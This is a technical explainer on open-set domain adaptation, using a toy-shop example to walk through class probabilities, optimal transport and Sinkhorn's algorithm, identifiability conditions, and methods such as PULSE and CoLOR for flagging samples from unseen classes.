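# Detecting samples from unseen classes in domain adaptation with class probabilities and transport couplings

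## The task and the concepts it needs

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that adjusts a classifier trained on labelled data from one setting to work on unlabelled data from another, where the inputs look different. Most work in the field assumes that both settings contain the same classes. In open-set domain adaptation, the new data also include classes for which the classifier had no labelled examples. The task is to classify the items that belong to known classes and flag the rest as unknown.

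Suppose a toy shop has labelled catalogue photographs of toy cats, dogs and horses on a white background. An engineer trains a classifier on them, and the shop then wants to use it to sort pencil sketches sent in by customers. Most of the sketches show cats, dogs and horses, but some show elephants, and the engineer doesn't know this. The photographs are the *source domain* and the sketches are the *target domain*. Cat, dog and horse are *known classes*, and elephant is an *unseen class*. A classifier with three outputs will label every elephant as a cat, dog or horse. A useful system has to recognise the known classes in sketches as well as photographs, and avoid assigning the elephants to any of them.

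Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, write the target data as a mixture. With $k$ known classes, and all unseen classes lumped together as class $k+1$,

$$P_T(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{T,[k]}(x,y) + \alpha\,P_{T,k+1}(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of target samples from unseen classes (for example, 0.2 if 100 of 500 sketches show elephants), $P_{T,[k]}$ is the distribution of the known classes in the target, and $P_{T,k+1}$ is the distribution of the unseen ones. The engineer has labelled samples from the source distribution $P_S$ and unlabelled samples from the whole mixture, but is given neither $\alpha$ nor the gap between $P_S$ and $P_{T,[k]}$.

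### What shifts, and which classes the domains share

That gap can take several forms. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays the same ($P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$ but $P_S(y|x) = P_T(y|x)$). *Label shift* means that the class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same ($P_S(y) \neq P_T(y)$ but $P_S(x|y) = P_T(x|y)$). A second catalogue shot by the same photographer, but with 60% cats instead of a third, would be an example of label shift. The sketches are closer to covariate shift, and if customers also prefer drawing cats, both shifts occur.

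Kechaou, Herault and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Set Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* that a new class can count as an extreme case of label shift, since its proportion goes from zero in the source to a positive value in the target. The detection literature more often calls the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*, and some authors treat "semantic shift" and "label shift" as synonyms. In what follows, label shift means only a change in the proportions of classes.

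Researchers sort the adaptation settings by comparing the set of source labels, $Y_S$, with the set of target labels, $Y_T$.

| Setting | Label sets | Sketches, if the photographs show cats, dogs and horses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | $Y_S = Y_T$ | cats, dogs, horses |
| Partial | $Y_T$ is a proper subset of $Y_S$ | cats, dogs |
| Open-set | $Y_S$ is a proper subset of $Y_T$ | cats, dogs, horses, elephants |
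| Universal | any overlap, and the engineer does not know which | for example cats, dogs, elephants |

The choice of row matters in practice. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, describes a typical failure of each kind of method. Closed-set methods assign samples from unseen classes to known ones. Open-set methods depend heavily on the rejection threshold. Universal methods must also estimate which classes are shared, and errors compound across clustering, pseudo-labels (labels the model assigns to unlabelled samples and then trains on) and the partition of the classes.

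The open-set setting has changed since it was introduced. *Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Panareda Busto and Gall, 2017) defined it with irrelevant images in both domains. The paper used Office, a dataset of 31 object classes in three domains, which are Amazon product photos on a white background, DSLR photos taken in an office, and webcam photos taken in an office. Ten classes were shared, ten more served as "unknown" in the source, and the last eleven served as "unknown" in the target. The classifier therefore had examples from outside the ten shared classes, but they came from different classes than the unknown images in the target. The method assigned each target image either to a source class, with a penalty equal to its squared distance from the class mean, or to the outliers, with a fixed penalty. It then fitted a linear map from source features to the assigned target images, and repeated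 the two steps.

Their figures give a first idea of how much the extra classes reduce accuracy. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on the source without adaptation averaged 87.0% over the six pairs of domains when only the ten shared classes were present. With the unknown classes added, its accuracy on the same target images of those ten classes fell to 65.6%, because it could now also mislabel them as "unknown". For the DSLR-to-Amazon pair, it fell from 79.4% to 40.0%. The adapted method's average accuracy fell less, from 93.7% to 82.4%.

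Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, removed the unknown source images, arguing that a collection diverse enough to represent "unknown" is hard to gather. The toy-shop example has this setting, and "open-set" refers to it from here on. You, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Domain Adaptation*, also removed the last piece of prior knowledge, which was how the two label sets are related. Either domain may now have private classes, so the horse photographs may have no counterpart among the sketches.

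### Two neighbouring tasks

Two older lines of work also deal with samples from classes outside the training set, and open-set adaptation often uses their methods. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier must label the known classes correctly and detect everything else. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a detector must flag inputs from outside the training distribution, or give a score that can be used to flag them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), treats the two as essentially the same problem, tested in different ways. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split a single dataset by class, for instance treating six of the handwritten digits in MNIST as known and the other four as unknown. In out-of-distribution detection, they train on one dataset, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and mix in another for testing,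 such as the house numbers of SVHN. The detector's main task is to flag the outside inputs, though it should not reduce accuracy on the known classes.

In open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, the known classes normally look the same at test time as they did in training. For example, a handwritten 3 in the test set is much like a handwritten 3 in the training set. In open-set adaptation, the known classes shift as well. The available data usually differ too. An out-of-distribution detector computes its score from the source data alone, while an adaptation method also has the unlabelled target samples. Sources disagree about which data open-set recognition uses. Chaudhari and colleagues describe its learners as having unlabelled target data, whereas Yang and colleagues place it among tasks where the learner first trains and then meets the test samples. The shift in the known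 classes is therefore a more reliable way to distinguish open-set adaptation from the other two tasks.

It also changes what counts as a mistake. Yang and colleagues mention work that aims to detect covariate shift and reject the affected inputs, which can be sensible in medical imaging, for example. Such a detector would be right to flag a sketch of a cat, but the toy shop would count that as an error because it adapted the classifier to recognise that cat.

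Benchmarks can mix new classes with changes in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) observes that both change together when a model trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) has to flag images from the scene collection Places. A detector could do well on such a test by responding to either change, so one with an excellent record on mixed tests may be a poor choice for the sketches. The paper proposes separate tests, using disjoint ImageNet categories to isolate new classes and corrupted or restyled images to isolate changes in appearance (covariate shift).

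### From logits to class probabilities

A neural-network classifier ends by computing one real number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $l_1,\dots,l_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(l_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k}\exp(l_m)}.$$

A classifier might give a sketch logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest probability, 0.665, is the classifier's *confidence*.

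Another sketch with logits −6, −7 and −8 would have exactly the same probabilities. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. They also add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". An elephant with a trunk vaguely like a horse's neck can get a high probability for horse merely because cat and dog fit even worse. Saito and colleagues add a logit for the unknown class, but that output needs training, and there are no labelled elephants to train it with.

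### Discrete optimal transport

The second tool compares whole datasets. Optimal transport treats each source sample as a small heap of mass and each target sample as a hole to fill, and finds the cheapest way of moving the one into the other. Source sample $i$ has mass $a_i$ and target sample $j$ has mass $b_j$. Both sets of masses sum to one, and in most applications every sample in a domain has the same mass. The *cost matrix* $C$ has an entry $C_{ij}$ for the price of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$, typically a distance between the features (the vectors a network computes from the two images). A *coupling*, or transport plan, is a matrix $P$ of non-negative entries, where $P_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from $i$ to $j$. It has to meet two marginal constraints:

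$$\sum_j P_{ij} = a_i \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j \quad\text{for every } j.$$

In the *balanced* transport problem, a coupling must move all the mass of each source sample and give each target sample exactly its assigned mass. The optimal coupling minimises the total cost $\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}$ among those that satisfy both constraints.

Two photographs and two sketches are enough to see it work. Let the rows stand for a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, the columns for a sketch of a cat and one of an elephant, and give every image mass ½. Let the costs be

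$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The elephant is far from both photographs. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows that in the two-by-two case a single number $s$, the mass going from the first source sample to the first target sample, fixes the entire coupling. Here that gives

$$P(s) = \begin{pmatrix} s & \tfrac12 - s \\ \tfrac12 - s & s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le s \le \tfrac12,$$

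and the total cost is $s + 4(\tfrac12 - s) + 2(\tfrac12 - s) + 4s = 3 - s$. The minimum is at $s = \tfrac12$, with a cost of 2.5. The cat photograph goes to the cat sketch, and the dog photograph goes in its entirety to the elephant.

Peyré also describes how to transfer labels with a coupling. Each target sample gets the average of the source labels, weighted by the mass it received from each source sample. This rule labels the elephant a dog with weight one. Raising both costs in the elephant's column from 4 to 400 would not change the label. The column must receive mass ½ in any case, so the total cost of every coupling would rise by the same 198 and the optimum would stay the same. Like softmax, balanced transport therefore loses information about how far a sample is from all the source classes at once. Kechaou and colleagues give this as their reason for not applying balanced transport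 directly to open-set data. One solution is unbalanced transport, which penalises departures from the marginals instead of forbidding them.

Exact solvers become slow on large datasets; Kechaou and colleagues report that the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples. The usual remedy is *entropic regularisation*, which subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the coupling's entropy, $-\sum P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, from the transport cost and so favours couplings that spread their mass. The solution then has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$ with $K_{ij} = \exp(-C_{ij}/\varepsilon)$, so only the scaling factors $u$ and $v$ need to be found.

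Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix. It first sets $u_i \leftarrow a_i/(Kv)_i$, which corrects the row sums but changes the column sums. It then sets $v_j \leftarrow b_j/(K^{\top}u)_j$, which corrects the column sums and disturbs the row sums a little less. It repeats these steps until both sets of sums are correct. The method is named after Richard Sinkhorn, who proved its convergence in 1964. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) credits a 2013 paper by Marco Cuturi with renewing interest in this form of regularisation in the data sciences. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and all $v_j = 1$ at the start, the example runs as follows, rounded to three decimal places.

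| After | cat photo → cat sketch | cat photo → elephant | dog photo → cat sketch | dog photo → elephant | Total on elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first row step | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| first column step | 0.260 | 0.142 | 0.240 | 0.358 | 0.500 |
| second row step | 0.323 | 0.177 | 0.201 | 0.299 | 0.476 |
| second column step | 0.308 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.314 | 0.500 |
| convergence | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

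After the first row step, when only the photographs' constraint holds, the elephant has received 0.083 of the mass and the cat sketch 0.917. The column step then multiplies the elephant's column by six to give it the required mass, which erases the sign that the elephant is far from the photographs.

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the final plan more blurred. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the cat photograph sends 0.256 to the cat sketch, barely more than the 0.25 of an even spread. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it sends 0.497, close to the exact answer of 0.5. The marginal constraints hold exactly for every $\varepsilon$, as *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) notes, so the elephant never receives less than half. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, $\exp(-C_{ij}/\varepsilon)$ can round to zero, which causes numerical problems. *Federated Sinkhorn* (2025) mentions the common fix, which is to do the updates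 on logarithms.

### Two ways of looking unfamiliar

A sketched cat lacks fur, colour and shading, so a classifier trained on photographs may give it a confidence of only 0.45. A sketched elephant, whose class is absent from the training photographs, may get 0.45 as well. No confidence threshold can then accept the cat and reject the elephant. Distances between features have the same problem, since a pencil sketch is some distance from every training photograph, whatever it depicts. A sample can be unfamiliar because of its appearance or its class, and a single score combines the two effects.

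The experiments show the confusion in both directions. On Office, Saito and colleagues found that accuracy averaged over the known classes and the unknown class was almost always higher than accuracy over the known classes alone, and they concluded that many known samples had been classified as unknown. Aligning the two domains first is meant to reduce the confusion by moving sketched cats towards photographed cats. But methods that match the whole target distribution to the source also move the elephants, which belong to the unknown class, and this makes them harder to detect.

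*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) tested four newer methods that update a model on incoming data, using corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods struggled to combine accuracy on known classes with detection of unknown ones, and they updated the model on some unknown samples. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, because without some assumption about how the known classes may shift, no method can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy, even when a perfect classifier exists.

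## Check that the unseen class can be identified at all

Suppose the engineer computes features for all the images and finds that 350 of the 500 sketches (70%) lie among the photographs, while the other 150 (30%) lie in a region with no photographs. Let $P_{\text{near}}$ and $P_{\text{far}}$ be the distributions of these two groups of sketches. World A below matches the obvious conclusion that the 150 sketches belong to an unseen class, while World B has no unseen class.

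| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen share $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Known classes in the target | $P_{\text{near}}$ | $0.7P_{\text{near}} + 0.3P_{\text{far}}$ |
| What the far sketches show | elephants | horses drawn as stick figures |
| Whole target | $0.7P_{\text{near}} + 0.3P_{\text{far}}$ | $0.7P_{\text{near}} + 0.3P_{\text{far}}$ |

The engineer has the same photographs and the same unlabelled sketches in both worlds, so a detector gives the same output in both. If it flags a fraction $f$ of the far group, it misses $0.3(1-f)$ of the sketches in World A and wrongly flags $0.3f$ of them in World B. The two errors add up to 0.3, so in one of the worlds the detector gets at least 15% of the sketches wrong. Neither more sketches nor a better score would help. The engineer needs either labels for some of the far sketches or an assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

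### When the known classes keep their appearance

One such assumption is label shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, apply it to the known classes, so each one looks the same in both domains, and allow a new class to appear in the target. The sketches violate this assumption, but a second catalogue by the same photographer, with some elephants added, would satisfy it. In that catalogue, horses and the other known classes could not appear in a region where the first catalogue had none of them, so anything in that region must be new.

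This still leaves the near region unresolved, because some elephants may look like horses. The problem arises even with one known class, where the task is *learning from positive and unlabelled data*. The learner has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with everything else. A target with 80% horses and 20% elephants can also be described as 70% horses and 30% a strange class, one third of which looks exactly like horses. To exclude the second description, researchers usually assume that some inputs occur only in the known class.

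Garg and colleagues prove that, with several known classes, the class shares are identifiable only under *weak positivity* (setting aside cases where some share is zero). This condition requires a set of inputs that the unseen class never produces and on which the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent. The condition is not sufficient. Their counterexample has five possible inputs and two known classes, with distributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.56, 0.3, 0.1, 0.04, 0). The target distribution is (0.356, 0.207, 0.09, 0.042, 0.305). It is consistent with known-class shares of 0.30 and 0.30, which leave 0.40 for an unseen class that never produces the third and fourth inputs. It is also consistent with shares of 0.19 and 0.50, which leave 0.31 for an unseen class that never produces the first and second. A learner who does not know which inputs the unseen class avoids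 cannot tell whether its share is 0.40 or 0.31.

Either of two stronger conditions removes the ambiguity. *Strong positivity* requires each known class to have some inputs that no other class, known or unseen, produces. Elephants may then overlap with cats and dogs, as long as some inputs are exclusive to cats and some to dogs. *Separability* requires that the unseen class produce no inputs that occur in the source and that the known classes be linearly independent. The known classes may then overlap each other everywhere, and the unseen share is the target mass outside the source region.

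The proof for strong positivity also gives a formula for the share $\pi_j$ of known class $j$ in the target:

$$\pi_j = \min_x r_j(x), \qquad r_j(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x|y=j)}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j,$$

where the minimum runs over the inputs that class $j$ can produce. At any such input, the target probability is $\pi_j P_S(x|y=j)$ plus whatever the other classes contribute. The ratio is therefore never below $\pi_j$, and it equals $\pi_j$ where the others contribute nothing. Here is a small catalogue with 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% elephants:

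| Visible feature | Cat | Dog | Elephant | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| collar | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| only legs and a tail | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| trunk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

For cats the ratios are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and 0.53/0.5 = 1.06, so the minimum gives the correct share of 0.5. For dogs they are 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 and 0.53/0.6 = 0.88, and the minimum, 0.3, is again correct. The remaining 0.2 is the elephants' share, twice what counting trunks would have given.

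### Estimating the unseen share from images

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for photographs, so Garg and colleagues use a classifier's output instead, in a method called Best Bin Estimation. They train the classifier on the source and use its predicted probability for class $j$ as a score. For each threshold $c$, they compute the fraction $F_{S,j}(c)$ of held-out source samples of class $j$ that score at least $c$, and the fraction $F_T(c)$ of target samples that do. If all the target samples that score at least $c$ belong to class $j$, then $F_T(c)/F_{S,j}(c)$ estimates $\pi_j$.

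Few samples remain above a very high threshold, so the ratio becomes noisy there. The method chooses the $c$ that minimises

$$\frac{F_T(c)}{F_{S,j}(c)} + \frac{1+\gamma}{F_{S,j}(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_j}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of held-out target samples, $n_j$ is the number of held-out source samples of class $j$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. Take 10,000 samples of each kind. Suppose 60% of cat photographs and 36% of the target score above 0.9 for cat, 30% and 15% score above 0.99, and 1% and 0.4% score above 0.999. The ratios are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. With the penalty they become about 0.65, 0.59 and 3.14, so the method picks 0.99 and estimates that half of the target images show cats.

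If other classes get into the top bin, the ratio is too high. Subtracting all the estimated shares from one then makes the unseen share too low, and the errors add up. With 20 known classes, overestimating each share by 0.01 lowers the unseen share by 0.2. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, therefore uses these estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes. It resamples the source to match them, which leaves a single positive-unlabelled problem with the whole resampled source as the known class. It then alternates between estimating $\alpha$ and training a discriminator between source and target. In each round it drops the fraction $1-\alpha$ of target samples that fit the label "new" worst, to keep the discriminator from memorising known samples as new.

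In tests with artificial label shift on CIFAR-10, the mean error in the estimated share of unseen samples was 0.008 for PULSE and 0.036 when a separate problem was solved for each class. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the errors were 0.078 and 0.298. Solving separate problems there detected 99.1% of the unseen samples but classified only 22.6% of the known ones correctly. A plain discriminator between source and target estimated the CIFAR-100 share more accurately than PULSE, with an error of 0.046, but its overall accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.4% for PULSE. An estimated share can also help set a rejection threshold, but only if the label-shift assumption behind it holds.

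### When the known classes shift as well

Chaudhari and colleagues show what can go wrong when it does not. They call any change in the distribution of the known classes *background shift*, and their Lemma 1 states that strong positivity is no longer enough once such changes are possible. The proof needs only four possible inputs. With its small constant set to 0.01, the distributions are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
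|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, class 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Source, class 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either the known classes have moved to input 3 and the unseen class produces input 4, or the reverse. Strong positivity holds in both cases because inputs 1 and 2 are exclusive to classes 1 and 2. Each case has a perfect detector, but the two detectors make opposite predictions. Any algorithm with error $e$ in one case has error $1-e$ in the other, so its expected error is at least 50% in one of them.

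The formula from the previous setting gives a wrong answer here, with no sign of the error. Inputs 1 and 2 never occur in the target, so both minimum ratios are zero and the estimated unseen share is 1, while the true share is 0.5.

Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with two requirements. *Support overlap* means that the known classes in the target produce only inputs that can also occur in the source, possibly in very different proportions. Separability means, as before, that the unseen class never produces inputs that can occur in the source. The four-input example satisfies overlap but violates separability, because the unseen class produces an input that also occurs, though rarely, in the source. When both requirements hold, a target sample belongs to the unseen class exactly when it lies outside the source region. The requirements exclude World B because its stick-figure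 horses violate support overlap.

Overlap is a strict requirement for sketches. A catalogue with 5% tabby cats and a target with 60% tabby cats satisfy it. But pencil drawings and photographs share no region of pixel space, so overlap can hold only among features that have lost most traces of the drawing style. Adaptation is meant to produce such features, and it may break separability in the process.

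### CoLOR and the domain discriminator

Under these assumptions, the detector should flag as much of the target as possible without flagging source samples. For a novelty score $h$ and a small tolerance $\beta$, the rule is

$$\max_h \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}} \mathbf{1}[h(x)>0] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} \mathbf{1}[h(x)>0] \le \beta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the 70/30 example, flagging the far group costs no photographs at all. Flagging part of the near group would also flag the photographs around it.

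CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition) applies this rule to neural networks. One network computes features for a classifier of the known classes and for ten novelty detectors. Each detector has a different minimum share of the target to flag, from 2% to 45%, and training makes it flag as few source samples as possible at that share. On held-out data, CoLOR then selects the detector that flags the most target samples while flagging fewer than 1% of source samples. The choice can matter a great deal. In one run on scene photographs, the ten detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.95, and this criterion selected one with 0.95 without using target labels. (AUROC is the probability that a random known sample gets a more familiar score than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance.)

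Because the rule tolerates flagging a few source samples, it can flag a known group that is rare in the source but common in the target. Suppose hairless cats appear in 5 of 1,000 source photographs and 100 of 500 target photographs. Overlap holds, but the rule still flags the hairless cats because they make up only 0.5% of the source and 20% of the target. An earlier error bound for constrained learning, which Chaudhari and colleagues cite, includes a term for how common an event can become in the target if its source probability is below $\beta$. For the same reason, the flagged share may be a poor estimate of $\alpha$. In five runs with an unseen class that made up about 6% of the target, the selected detectors flagged 8% to 18% of the held-out target samples.

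The natural alternative is a *domain discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell source from target samples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its score approaches $\log(P_T(x)/P_S(x))$. This is infinite for a separable unseen class and finite for known classes, so the discriminator would separate the unseen class from the known classes perfectly. But with limited data, it can reach a low training error by learning the background shift and memorising the few unseen samples.

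Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a discriminator trained to separate source from target samples can fail to detect the unseen class in a linear model with more dimensions than samples. The source is a Gaussian cloud centred at $\mu$, the known target samples are centred at $-\mu$, and the unseen ones at $-\eta$. The discriminator must give every source sample a score of at most −1 and every target sample at least 1. The solution with the smallest weights relies on $\mu$ and fits the few unseen samples using the noise in each one. The constrained version only has to keep source scores at or below 0. Under the theorem's conditions, with high probability, the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and the constrained version's is above 0.9.

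Those conditions are very restrictive, though. They require $\lVert\eta\rVert \ge 16/\sqrt{N_T}$ and together imply $\lVert\eta\rVert < 1/(16\sqrt{N_{T,1}})$, where $N_{T,1}$ is the number of unseen samples among the $N_T$ target samples. Both bounds can hold only if the unseen share is below 1 in 65,536, and even the loosest restatement in the appendix allows no more than 1 in 1,024. The theorem shows that the discriminator can fail, but it does not cover the unseen shares in the paper's experiments.

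A simulation with the same kind of data and an unseen share of 15% is closer to practice. When $\lVert\eta\rVert$ was 1, the discriminator's AUROC was 0.51 and CoLOR's was 0.94. As the unseen class moved closer to the rest, CoLOR's AUROC fell to 0.70 at $\lVert\eta\rVert = 0.3$ and to 0.09, much worse than chance, at $\lVert\eta\rVert = 0.1$.

### Results on images and reviews

The main experiments create background shift within known classes. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the known classes are types of indoor scene, such as workplaces and shops, and the proportions of their subtypes differ between source and target. The unseen class is a type of natural outdoor scene. The CIFAR-100 experiments likewise change the mix of species among fishes, birds, flowers and aquatic mammals, and add an unseen class such as rockets. In Amazon Reviews, the classes are product categories and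 the shift is between positive and negative reviews.

The table gives AUROC and then AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is high when the samples with the highest novelty scores are from the unseen class. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about $\alpha$.

| Dataset (mean $\alpha$) | CoLOR | Domain discriminator | PULSE | Strongest other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (0.07) | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.15 | ANNA: 0.93 / 0.73 |
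| CIFAR-100 (0.07) | 0.77 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.17 | ZOC: 0.95 / 0.74 |
| Amazon Reviews (0.16) | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.21 | uPU: 0.76 / 0.51 |

SUN397 gives the clearest evidence that background shift matters, because Chaudhari and colleagues tested the methods on it both with and without the shift. Under the shift, the discriminator's AUPRC fell from 1.00 to 0.54, while CoLOR's fell only from 0.99 to 0.91. PULSE's low score under shift is weaker evidence about its label-shift assumption, because its AUPRC was only 0.20 without the shift. Better features narrowed the gap between the discriminator and CoLOR. With the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, the discriminator reached 0.87 under shift and CoLOR reached 0.95.

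The advantage is smaller on the other datasets. On Amazon Reviews, CoLOR is barely ahead of uPU, a standard loss for positive-unlabelled learning. On CIFAR-100, ZOC is far ahead of CoLOR. ZOC uses CLIP and no source data. CLIP's training data are not public, so nobody can check whether the "unseen" classes were absent from them. CoLOR also does less well on OSCR, which combines classification of the known classes with rejection of the unseen one. It scored 0.81 on SUN397, against 0.68 for the next best method, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 0.59, below PULSE's 0.62.

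Performance depended heavily on $\alpha$, the unseen class's share of the target data. On SUN397, CoLOR had its clearest lead when $\alpha$ was below 0.2, and the other methods quickly caught up in AUPRC once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.3. All the baselines failed when $\alpha$ was below 0.01. Results from a benchmark where a third of the target samples are from the unseen class may therefore be a poor guide to performance when only one in fifty is.

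### The open-set term in an error bound

Another line of theory asks how large a classifier's error on the target can be. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation: Theoretical Bound and Algorithm*, proved the first such bound for the open-set case. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{R_T(h)}{1-\alpha} \le R_S(h) + d(P_{T,[k]},P_S) + \lambda + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{U_T(h)}{1-\alpha} - U_S(h).$$

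$R_T$ and $R_S$ are the errors of classifier $h$ on the target and the source. The discrepancy $d$ measures how much the distribution of known-class inputs differs between the two domains. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one domain than on the other, and $d$ is twice the largest such difference in average disagreement over all pairs of classifiers. The constant $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that a single classifier can have on the source and the known part of the target.

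The new term is $\Delta$, the *open-set difference*. $U_T$ is the average loss $h$ would have if every target sample were labelled "unknown", and $U_S$ is the same for the source. Under 0-1 loss, they are the fractions of target and source samples that $h$ does not flag as unknown. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a classifier that flags nothing has $\Delta = 1/0.7 - 1 \approx 0.43$, and one that flags exactly the unseen class has $\Delta = 0.7/0.7 - 1 = 0$. $(1-\alpha)\Delta$ differs from the unseen class's contribution to the error by at most $d/2$, so minimising $\Delta$ helps to detect the unseen class, provided the known classes are well aligned. Minimising $\Delta$ also resembles CoLOR's rule, because it rewards flagging target samples and penalises flagging source samples.

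The bound does not remove the ambiguity between Worlds A and B. Consider a classifier that flags the far group and makes no errors on the source. In World A, if the near group matches the source, both $d$ and $\Delta$ are zero. In World B, $\alpha$ is zero, so $\Delta = 0.7 - 1 = -0.3$, but $d$ is at least 0.6, and the bound allows for the classifier's 30% error. The engineer can determine $U_T$ and $U_S$ from unlabelled data, but not $\alpha$, $d$ or $\lambda$ unless they already know which samples are unseen.

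Fang and colleagues' algorithm replaces the weights on $U_T$ and $U_S$ with tuning parameters and aligns the source with the target samples that the current classifier accepts as known. This can work well, but early mistakes about which samples are known also affect the alignment. *Open-set DA via Joint Error based PU Learning* also criticises existing methods for not explicitly minimising the joint error, the quantity behind $\lambda$. For universal adaptation, where the source may also have private classes, *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that comparable theory is still lacking.

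### What the engineer can check

Testing a domain discriminator on held-out, unlabelled samples will show whether part of the target lies away from the source. However, this test cannot distinguish a new class from a known class whose appearance has changed.

Other checks can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Under label shift and strong positivity, the estimated shares of the known classes should sum to at most one, so a sum clearly above one means that an assumption or an estimate is wrong. A sum below one does not show that the assumptions hold, as the four-input example showed. The engineer can also use held-out photographs to check whether dogs fall in the classifier's top bin for cats, but needs labelled target samples to check for elephants.

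Separability is similarly hard to test in advance. Chaudhari and colleagues measured it by training a classifier on labelled samples of both the known and the unseen classes, and considered an AUROC and AUPRC above 0.98 ideal. Amazon Reviews fell short of this, though CoLOR still outperformed the other methods on it. An engineer has no labelled elephants, but can follow their suggestion to treat some known classes as unseen and vary their share. Treating horses as unseen would show how rare a horse-like class can become before the detector fails to detect it, though elephants might be easier or harder to detect.

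Labeling a few well-chosen target samples can tell the engineer more than any of these checks. In the 70/30 example, looking at ten random sketches from the far group would show whether they are elephants or stick-figure horses. Sampling at random from the whole target is enough only if the unseen class is common. If the class makes up 30% of the target, a sample of ten will include none of it about 3% of the time, but at 1%, a sample of a hundred will include none of it about 37% of the time. For a rare class, the engineer therefore needs a score that ranks the most likely candidates first.

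## Score each target sample from its class probabilities

The classifier the engineer trained on photographs can already supply such a score. It should assign most of the probability for a sketched cat to the cat class, but spread the probability more evenly for an elephant, which fits none of the classes. *Known-class Aware Self-ensemble for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2019) builds a method on this expectation and trains the network to widen the difference.

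Confidence, the largest probability, is the simplest measure of the spread. It ranges from $1/k$ for a perfectly even prediction over $k$ known classes to 1. The *margin* is the largest probability minus the second largest. *Entropy* uses all the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j.$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log k$ when the classes share it equally, so dividing by $\log k$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Low confidence, a small margin or high entropy suggests an unseen class. Here are the scores for three sketches:

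| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.99 |

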